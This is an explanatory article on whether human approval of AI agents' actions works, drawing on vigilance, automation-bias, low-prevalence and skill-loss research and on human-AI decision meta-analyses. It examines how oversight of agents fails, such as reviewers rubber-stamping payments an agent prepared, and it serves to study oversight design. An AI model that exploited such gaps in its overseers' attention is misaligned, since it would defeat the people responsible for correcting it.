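# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI agents: does "AI executes, humans decide" work for high-stakes, multi-step tasks?

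## What is the human supposed to do when an AI agent does the work?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person supervises an AI system and can influence what it does or the consequences. In one common form, known as human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. Companies and regulators now apply this idea to AI agents, which are systems that carry out whole tasks instead of only answering questions. The agent does the work and a person makes the decisions, an arrangement summarized by the slogan "AI executes, humans decide". Whether it protects anyone depends on what the person does. They may find the agent's errors and supply judgment that it lacks, or they may approve work that they have not checked and sometimes could not check.

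### From request to result

Researchers have no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two company definitions. OpenAI's emphasizes what the user gets, describing agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's emphasizes who directs the work, describing them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Both fit a simpler definition of an AI agent as an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running commands, using websites or sending payments.

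A task usually starts with a user's request, which the agent breaks into smaller jobs before drafting a plan. It then acts through tools, which are software that lets it open a file, click a button or run a program. The agent uses what each tool returns to choose its next action, often changing the plan, until it delivers a result. Many agents also show a trace, which is a record of the plan, the actions and the agent's stated reasons for them.

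Suppose a finance clerk tells an agent to pay a month's 15 supplier invoices. The agent matches each invoice against the purchase order and delivery note, compares its bank details with those on file (editing the file where they differ), and sends the money. At three actions per invoice, that makes 45. Logging in, collecting the invoices, drawing up a payment plan, checking the balance and writing a summary bring the total to about 50.

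Most of these steps are routine and harmless, but the same invoice can arrive twice, and a notice of a supplier's new bank account can come from a thief. Once the agent has edited the supplier's file, the payment that follows looks normal. The transfer may also be irreversible, meaning that its effects are impossible or very hard to undo. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) has published guidance for companies that use agents. Its *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives updating a customer database and making a payment as examples of where agents bring new risks.

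### Four points of decision

The clerk first decides the goal. "Pay this month's invoices" leaves open whether to pay a disputed bill, or whom to pay first if cash runs short, so the agent will guess. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) makes the general point that agents act with less human oversight than chatbots and so have more room to misread what a user wants.

Next, the clerk can approve the plan, which here is a list of fifteen payments with amounts and dates. While the agent works, it can also pause before individual actions, such as replacing an account number or sending a sum, and show a permission prompt, a message that asks a person to approve that one action. Finally, the clerk can accept or reject the result. By then the money has gone, so a rejection can start an attempt to recover it but cannot prevent the payment.

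Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans the coding agent presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests. People may review plans more carefully, but plans may also be wrong more often or leave more room for differences of taste.

Developers choose which of these decisions a user gets. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue this by keeping the model, tools and request the same and changing only the user's role. An operator does the planning and asks the agent for help. A collaborator edits the agent's plan, divides up the work and can take over at any time. A consultant comments on the plan and the progress but may be unable to take control. An approver can see the plan but not influence it, and the agent contacts them only when it cannot proceed alone, such as when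 it lacks a password or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer has activity logs and an emergency off-switch.

In "AI executes, humans decide", the human is mostly an approver. Feng and colleagues consider that role ideal for tasks with many lower-stakes decisions, but for high-stakes work that requires expertise they favour the operator, who also keeps control of the planning. If they are right, an organisation that hands a dangerous task to an agent and keeps only the approvals has chosen the wrong role from the start. Their argument is about design and is not based on a trial with users. They also leave open how an agent in the approver setup can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to ask about, and how to keep disengaged users from "meaningless rubber stamping".

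### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the agent waits for approval before it acts. For example, if an agent makes payments and the clerk who approves them goes to lunch, no money moves. With a human on the loop, the agent acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can step in, so the payments go out even if the clerk is at lunch. With a human out of the loop, the agent makes the payments and nobody is in a position to step in.

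Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, also use "out of the loop" to describe an operator who is formally in charge but has lost track of what the system is doing. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved and reduce such "out-of-the-loop performance problems". A clerk who counts as in the loop under the first definition can therefore still be out of the loop in this sense.

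The idea of intermediate levels of automation goes back to work on undersea vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people operate remote vehicles and their mechanical arms when a computer shares control, and proposed a ten-level scale of automation. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and never intended the scale as guidance for designers.

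*Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a systematic review, uses a version of the scale that later researchers reworded. At level 1 a person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, and at level 3 it offers a shortlist. At level 4 it proposes one option, which the person may accept or reject, and at level 5 it carries out its proposal if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 only if its own rules call for it. At level 10 it decides and acts alone. The change from in the loop to on the loop comes between levels 5 and 6.

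A single number doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Designers can automate each class to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the invoice task, the agent acquires information when it collects the documents, analyses it when it matches them, selects an action when it decides whom to pay and how much, and implements that action when it sends the money.

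On this model, "AI executes, humans decide" means automating three of the functions and keeping the selection manual. But the clerk selects using documents the agent gathered and matches it made, so errors in the first two functions look like facts to the clerk. The agent also makes small selections all the time, such as treating two similar supplier names as one company, and few of these appear in a prompt. Parasuraman and colleagues caution that automation changes human activity instead of merely replacing it, and can place new coordination demands on the operator.

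These scales still shape policy for agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces their history from the undersea work through the levels of driving automation. It then adopts the five user roles of Feng and colleagues.

### Why organisations want a person there

The most obvious reason to keep a human involved is accountability, since nobody can discipline or sue software. A company can ask a named clerk why a payment went out. MDDI insists that humans remain ultimately accountable, and advises organisations to define "significant checkpoints at which human approval is required". Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which developed the framework, gives high-stakes and irreversible actions as examples. It also calls for regular audits of whether the oversight still works, because of automation bias.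 This is people's tendency to rely on an automated system's advice, or its lack of a warning, instead of looking for evidence themselves.

People also know things that aren't in any file. The clerk may have heard that a delivery arrived damaged and that the purchasing department is withholding payment. Assigning judgment to people and speed to machines is an old idea. In a list published in 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts credited humans with improvisation, inductive reasoning and judgment, and machines with quick responses and precise force. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* calls the list obviously out of date because computers and sensors have overtaken people in several of its categories.

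Another hope is that human oversight will improve decisions, because a person might catch what the system misses and the two together might do better than either alone. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) surveyed the research on this in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* and found mixed results. Operators caught automated systems' errors in some studies, but in others people accepted faulty outputs, or overrode accurate ones because they trusted themselves too much. The survey also notes the irony that developers build many AI systems to outperform human experts, and organisations then appoint those experts to supervise them.

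The remaining reason to keep a human involved is legitimacy. A decision about someone's benefits or job application may seem more acceptable if a person who understands social norms made the final call. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Sterz and colleagues cite critics who suspect that oversight can serve merely to legitimise imperfect systems.

An organisation can get some of these benefits without the others. For example, requiring a signature gives a company someone to hold accountable even if the signer read nothing, but it only helps correct errors that the signer finds.

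### What the person needs

Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and identify four conditions a person must meet to achieve it.

The person needs causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives them only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores objections by default. In the invoice task, a "reject" button that works only after the bank has processed the transfer would also be a pseudo-option.

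They also need epistemic access, or "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation", including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. This knowledge need not be perfect. But if the agent changed the account number ten steps earlier and the prompt shows only an amount and a supplier's name, the clerk lacks the most important fact.

Self-control, the third condition, means being able to choose any of the available courses of action and follow it through. Exhaustion or boredom can destroy it. Sterz and colleagues describe a job overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles that is so uneventful that a normal person cannot keep their mind from wandering. They treat this as a failure of oversight even though the person has a working button and good information. Relying on automation can also cause complacency, which is poor monitoring by someone who assumes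 the system is working well.

Finally, the person must have fitting intentions, meaning that they must want to reduce the risk. Malice is the extreme way to fail this condition, but conflicting duties are more common. For example, a clerk whose manager counts late payments has a reason to approve payments rather than hold them up. Accountability can also discourage intervention, since a reviewer who must file a report after every override may stop overriding.

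On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. In a simulated oversight task in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about the situation, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. What they felt may differ from what they knew or caused, but the finding should still worry a company that uses approvals mainly to assign blame.

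The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, not measurement. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much a given task requires.

### Checking and appearing to check

Verifying an output means establishing that it is right. The clerk would check a changed account number by phoning the supplier on a number already on file, and a delivery by looking at the warehouse's own records. This takes time and requires evidence that did not pass through the agent. Validating an output in name only means accepting it after a look. For example, the clerk sees that the summary lists fifteen payments and the total seems about right, then clicks "approve", which leaves the same entry in the log as if they had verified the payments.

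Two measures help tell them apart. Each action a reviewer sees is either good or bad, and the reviewer either stops it or lets it through.

| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Bad action | Caught error | Missed error |
| Good action | False alarm | Correct approval |

The catch rate is the share of all bad actions or outputs that the reviewer stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of all good ones that the reviewer stops.

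Suppose that 2 of the 50 steps in the invoice task are bad, and that the clerk reviews every step. A clerk who stops one of the bad steps and three of the 48 good ones has a catch rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of about 6%. A clerk who approves everything without reading is right 96% of the time but has a catch rate of zero. A clerk who rejects everything catches both errors but also stops every good step, so no invoices are paid.

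So accuracy and the number of rejections are each weak evidence, on their own, of how well a reviewer catches bad actions. Users who turn down 3% of permission requests could be stopping every bad action or none of them. Calculating the catch rate requires knowing which actions were bad, so experimenters often plant errors in the work and count how many a reviewer finds. A finance department has no list of the errors in its own work, so a missed error stays recorded as an approval until something exposes it, such as a supplier asking about a missing payment.

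## What does relying on automation do to attention and skill?

Researchers were planting errors and counting how many went unnoticed long before AI agents existed. The work began with wartime aircrews who hunted German submarines in the Bay of Biscay, watching for small blips on radar screens during long flights. According to the National Academies' *Workload Transition*, the crews were extensively trained and clearly motivated, yet they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

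In Mackworth's clock test (1948), a volunteer spent two hours watching a pointer move around a plain dial, one step every second. The volunteer had to press a key whenever the pointer moved two steps, which happened rarely and at irregular intervals. Volunteers missed roughly 15% of these double steps in the first half-hour and about a quarter or more in each half-hour after that. They also became slower to respond. Shorter sessions, breaks and feedback all helped.

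Psychologists call this ability to keep watching for rare signals "vigilance." It declines over time when people watch an uneventful display, even without automation or misplaced trust. But the decline is partial, and Mackworth's volunteers were still catching most of the double steps at the end of two hours.

### What a reliable machine adds

In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers on a flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with faults on the engine gauges. They also had to notice when the system missed a fault. Its reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the system's failures than those with varying reliability. Other volunteers, who had only the gauges to watch, detected failures very efficiently whether or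 not the system's reliability varied.

People looked away from the gauges because the automation performed steadily and they had other tasks to do, which is a different problem from the one Mackworth found. A finance clerk who answers an agent's prompts between phone calls is in a similar position, but a clerk with nothing else to do may check quite well, at least for a while.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, studied automation that also gives advice. According to Aviation Today (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic simulator, half with an automated aid and half with only their instruments. The aid monitored the aircraft and recommended actions, and was very reliable but not perfect.

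The aid's failures led to two kinds of mistake. An omission error is failing to respond to a problem because the aid did not warn of it. A commission error is following the aid's recommendation when other evidence shows it is wrong. When the aid missed a real event, students using it responded about 59% of the time, while students without it responded to the same events about 97% of the time. Students with the aid also followed most of its wrong recommendations, even though the instruments in front of them were correct. These results show that people who could read the instruments often stopped doing so. They cover only the events that the aid got wrong, so they do not show that people are always worse off with an aid.

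Complacency and automation bias overlap, but complacency is a failure to monitor and automation bias is a failure in deciding. A clerk who stops opening the delivery notes because the agent's matches have always been right is complacent. A clerk shows automation bias if they see a different account number in a supplier's letter but pay anyway because the agent marked the account as verified. Either can lead to an omission error. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research on both and explains them with a single model based on attention.

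People can also lose track of a situation while they are still watching it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had volunteers do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes recommendations from stored rules, and varied how much control the volunteers kept. When the system failed, people with low situation awareness, or a poor grasp of what was going on, took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of low awareness was a shift from active to passive processing. People understand a route much less well when they read someone else's than when they work it out themselves.

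Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis, *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation*. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced people's situation awareness and made them worse at coping when the automation failed. These problems were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions.

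That result seems to favour "AI executes, humans decide" only when a person makes the selection. When an agent asks a clerk to approve a payment, the agent has already selected it, and the clerk's role is closer to a veto. The experiments give little reason to expect that someone with a veto stays as well informed as someone who makes the choice.

### Missing what is rare

As an agent improves, its errors become rarer, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), where volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to baggage screening. Volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

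Later work found even higher miss rates. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites laboratory miss rates of 40% or more among untrained observers when 10% or fewer of the images contain a target. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

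When targets are rare, people's hits and false alarms both fall. This is usually taken to suggest that searchers demand stronger evidence before they report a target and give up sooner on images that seem empty (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*). In the invoice task, a manager who looked only at false alarms would think the reviewer was improving, even though the reviewer's catch rate was also falling.

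When a machine makes fewer errors, fewer can get past the reviewer in total, even if the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. Suppose the miss rates from Wolfe and colleagues apply to a set of 1,000 images. If 500 contain a tool and the searcher misses 7%, 35 tools get through. If 10 contain a tool and the searcher misses 30%, only 3 get through. But if the few remaining errors are the expensive ones, such as a payment to a thief, the reviewer is worst at catching the errors that matter most.

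Researchers disagree about how much of the effect comes from haste. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff argued that many misses are hasty responses, in which the person has seen the target but has already pressed the key for "nothing there". When they let people correct their last answer, miss rates fell sharply. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used harder, more realistic images and found that many misses remained even when people could correct their answers. A short delay between approving a payment and sending it would therefore let the clerk reverse a hasty approval, but it would not help with an error the clerk never saw.

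### Could looking away be reasonable?

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki objected to the term "complacency" itself. Someone with several things to monitor cannot look at all of them all the time. The best strategy is to look at each one about as often as its failure rate and the harm a miss would cause justify, so a source that almost never fails needs only an occasional look. Even a person who follows this strategy perfectly will miss some failures that occur between looks, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher would have to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

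How much checking is reasonable depends on the cost of a check and the cost of an error. Suppose checking a payment takes $5 of the clerk's time and one payment in 1,000 is wrong. If a wrong payment costs $500, skipping a check costs 50 cents on average, so checking every payment wastes money. If a wrong payment costs $50,000, skipping a check costs $50 on average, so the clerk should check every payment, assuming a check reliably finds the error.

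This objection applies most strongly to the 1993 experiment. People who looked less at a system with steady reliability may have been using their attention sensibly, since the experiment compared steady with varying reliability but set no standard for how much looking was right. The objection also applies in part to the low-prevalence effect. An ideal observer would demand more evidence for a rare target if a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, so doing this is a mistake only where misses are much worse, as in cancer screening.

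Other results withstand this objection. Mackworth's volunteers had no competing task to save their attention for. In the flight simulator, glancing at an instrument took almost no effort, yet many of the students followed advice that the instruments contradicted. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) came closest to answering the objection in *Misuse of automated decision aids*. They gave 24 people a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults, and measured how much of the information needed to verify each diagnosis the participants checked. Participants checked too little of it, and those who followed a false diagnosis had checked the least.

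Endsley and Kiris's finding survives the objection because it doesn't depend on why people disengage. An operator who reasonably stopped following the details still takes longer to recover. Likewise, a clerk who had good reason not to check a faulty payment has still let it through. The objection does change the remedy. Telling people to be more attentive makes little sense if they are already dividing their attention well, so an employer who wants more checking has to give them more time or fewer other duties. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) similarly criticise the term "over-reliance", which they think suggests the wrong causes and leads organisations to choose training even where it doesn't address the problem.

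### Experience, training and a second pair of eyes

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

Some training reduces overreliance on automation. Bahner and colleagues found that participants who experienced failures of the aid during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. In *Automation bias and errors: are crews better than individuals?* (2000), Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt warned volunteers about automation bias and the errors it causes. The volunteers then made fewer commission errors but just as many omission errors. This may be because people can be suspicious of a recommendation they see, but have nothing to prompt suspicion when the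 aid fails to give a warning.

In the same experiment, two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes work in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets. Searching in pairs failed, as did forcing people to respond more slowly. Only inserting bursts of trials with many targets and telling people how they had done worked, but it also raised the number of false alarms. These pairs worked together on the same display, so the results are weaker evidence about a second reviewer who checks independently, without knowing the first one's answer.

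Another common suggestion is to make people accountable, and many organisations put a named person in charge of an agent for this reason. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested the idea with professional pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. This link was found only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. Pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they had expected to see but that had not been there, so a reviewer's later account of whether they checked may be unreliable.

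### Bainbridge's ironies

These experiments lasted minutes or hours. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered what happens to operators over a working life. The paper deals mostly with industrial plants and is largely an argument, though it draws on experiments.

Designers may regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but they can automate only the tasks that someone has worked out how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of the remaining tasks and little support for doing them. The operator must also monitor the automatic system and take over or call for help when it goes wrong.

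Taking over requires skill, and physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent years only watching may have become a beginner again. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than average at a time when lack of practice has left them with less.

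Taking over also requires knowledge. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, for which classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire the skills to do so.

Even a knowledgeable operator needs to know the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must act at once in an emergency doesn't have time to do this and decides on minimal information.

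Monitoring automation is harder than it is supposed to be. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's research for the claim that nobody, however motivated, can keep effective visual attention on an uneventful source for more than about half an hour. Designers can add alarms, but then someone must notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

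The more serious problem is that the operator must check a computer that the company installed because it makes these decisions better. The computer can work faster and consider more factors, so no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, and has no good basis for that if human judgment was inadequate to begin with. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task", Bainbridge writes. The last irony is that the most successful systems may need the most expensive operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene and so get the least practice.

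Bainbridge's remedies include having operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impractical. Another is to make the computer decide by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if that is less efficient.

"Impossible" is too strong for the evidence on vigilance, because Mackworth's volunteers still caught many signals and people monitored gauges efficiently when they had no other task. The argument about checking decisions also assumes that a checker has to match the computer's reasoning. This is often true for a chemical process, but a person can often check an invoice by calling the supplier. Bainbridge also grants that people without time pressure can be "impressive problem solvers". People can have that time when an agent waits for approval, provided that their employer lets them take it, but not when a reactor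 is failing.

The claims about skill do not depend on time pressure. If people who stop doing a job gradually lose the ability to do it, they will eventually be unable to tell good work from bad, however long the agent waits for their decision. For decades this loss of skill was easier to argue for than to measure, but researchers have begun to measure it in people who work with AI.

### Skill loss among doctors

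In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen as the camera moves. Across 20 randomised trials, they raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points on average.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how doctors performed without AI after they had begun using it. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies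 and averaged 27.6 years of experience. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

This was an observational comparison of two periods, so the AI may not have caused the drop of a fifth in three months, which would be alarming if it did. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not rule out other differences between the periods, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and other trends over time as possible explanations. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

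Two of the study's other results can also be interpreted in more than one way. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the decline was stronger in centres that had started with higher detection rates, which they took as a sign that AI can influence even skilled doctors. But unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway, so some of this pattern would appear without any loss of skill. In comments published in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also advised caution about blaming AI alone.

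A later trial did not find the same thing. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Share of examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
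|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The trial used a less established measure than the adenoma rate, since doctors estimate polyp size by eye. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. Those doctors were also still learning throughout, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill.

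Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final period. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors still knew how to find adenomas but had become used to a system that pointed them out, and looked less carefully on the days when it was off. That would be closer to complacency than to the fading skills Bainbridge described, and easier to reverse. It would still matter for oversight, because a person who supervises an agent usually works where AI is in regular use, as the Polish doctors did.

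For trainees, the effect may even be positive. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures when working independently, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

### Learning a job that AI already does

The next generation that Bainbridge described now exists in programming, where beginners can have an AI system write code they have not yet learned to write. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether beginners learn less that way. According to Anthropic, 52 mostly junior software engineers had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant able to write the correct code. Everyone then took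 a quiz without AI.

The engineers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who didn't. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

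Results seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four who had it do everything averaged 39%. The seven who asked it only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. The highest average, 86%, came from people who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood. That group had only two people, as the newsletter Engineer's Codex points out. Participants also chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

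Engineer's Codex also objects that the quiz left out code writing, the skill AI helps with most, and that a 35-minute tutorial is too short to show much about how people form a skill. The objection about time is a good one, since the trial doesn't show whether the gap would grow or close over a year at work. The lack of code-writing questions matters less for oversight, because someone who oversees an agent needs to read code and find faults in it more than to write it, and the quiz tested those abilities.

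Other experiments have found similar losses. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students with AI scored 89% on a coding assessment, and 26 students without it scored 69%. But the students without AI did better on a quiz about what they had learned, both immediately and at a later date. Just after the session, 85% of them could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 48% of the students with AI. People who can't remember code they submitted minutes ago would probably struggle to defend or correct it.

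*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found a loss on simpler tasks. In one experiment, 667 people solved fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant that the researchers removed before the last three problems. The other group had a sidebar of worked solutions, which the researchers removed at the same point to rule out the change of screen as a cause. The people who had used AI gave up more readily and did worse on their own.

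The clearest contrary result comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. One group could use AI, and about 70% of its students did. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, this group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the group that could not use AI, and it was still 3.9 points ahead a week later.

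Most of the students who used AI had it explain things to them, but 9% had it write for them. Those 9% handed in better essays on the day, but their advantage was gone when they wrote without help a week later. Students chose how to use the AI, so those who had it write for them may have been weaker or less interested students.

A larger trial by Bastani and colleagues, described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), did assign the kind of help students received. It included about a thousand high-school students. One group used an ordinary AI tutor for mathematics, and another used a version that offered hints instead of solutions. Students with the ordinary tutor did 48% better on practice problems but then 17% worse than the control group on an exam without AI. Those with the hints version did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss on the exam.

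This fits Bainbridge's claim that people learn a process by working on it. It also suggests that people may learn less under the usual arrangement with agents, in which they hand over the whole task and read the result. A clerk who asks an agent to explain how it matched an invoice is using it like the students who kept what they learned, but one who asks it to pay the invoices hands over the work they would have learned from.

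Fan concludes that none of the evidence supports a claim about whole populations in either direction. The trials are small and specific to their settings, and the large datasets on AI use do not record what people can do without it.

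## Does giving a person the final say improve single AI decisions?

Most experiments on human oversight involve one decision at a time. An AI system recommends a diagnosis or a job candidate, and a person accepts the recommendation or overrides it. This should be easier than supervising an agent, because the reviewer has only one thing to judge and the evidence is on the screen. Researchers can also measure how well the AI would have done alone, which few employers know about the systems their staff supervise.

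### Better than people, worse than the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI gave input and the person made the final decision.

Each comparison used Hedges' g to measure the gap between the human-AI combination and either the person or the AI, whichever did better alone. Hedges' g is the combination's average score minus the better partner's, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary) and corrected for small-sample bias. This puts accuracy, error rates and quality ratings on one scale. Across 370 comparisons, g averaged −0.23. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that would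 put the combination about 2 points below the better partner.

On average, people working with AI did much better than people alone (g = +0.64), but worse than the better of the two partners, which was often the AI. The claim that people and AI together did worse than either one is therefore wrong, though it appears in the paper's own discussion section and in some later papers.

Outperforming the better partner working alone is a demanding standard. The researchers identified the better partner after seeing the results, but an employer who has never tested the AI and the staff separately doesn't know which is better. When the two are close, the winner is also decided partly by chance, which makes it look slightly better than it is. Still, the comparison is relevant to an employer who keeps a person in charge to improve on the AI, because that employer is claiming that the two together will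 outperform the AI alone.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both (g = +0.46), but when the AI did, the combination performed well below it (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. In sorting bird images, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI, which would explain both results, but they did not test this.

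The type of task also mattered. Combinations showed a performance loss when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27) and a gain when people created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19, though chance could explain that gain). Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. Effects varied widely between experiments, so the averages are poor predictors of the effect in any particular workplace.

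These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers had AI agents find and analyse experiments with generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. The agents collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). This time, explanations went with larger gains over people alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, but an AI system from another company found no wrong averages or sample sizes in the 30 papers it rechecked.

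### Following bad advice

A person with the final say can accept a wrong recommendation. Skitka and colleagues found this error, called a commission error, among students in a flight simulator, and it also occurs among professionals doing their own jobs.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had radiologists score breast X-rays on the standard BI-RADS scale, with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. According to the radiological society RSNA (2023), inexperienced readers gave the correct score in almost 80% of cases when the suggestion was right and in less than 20% when it was wrong. Readers averaging more than 15 years of experience were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

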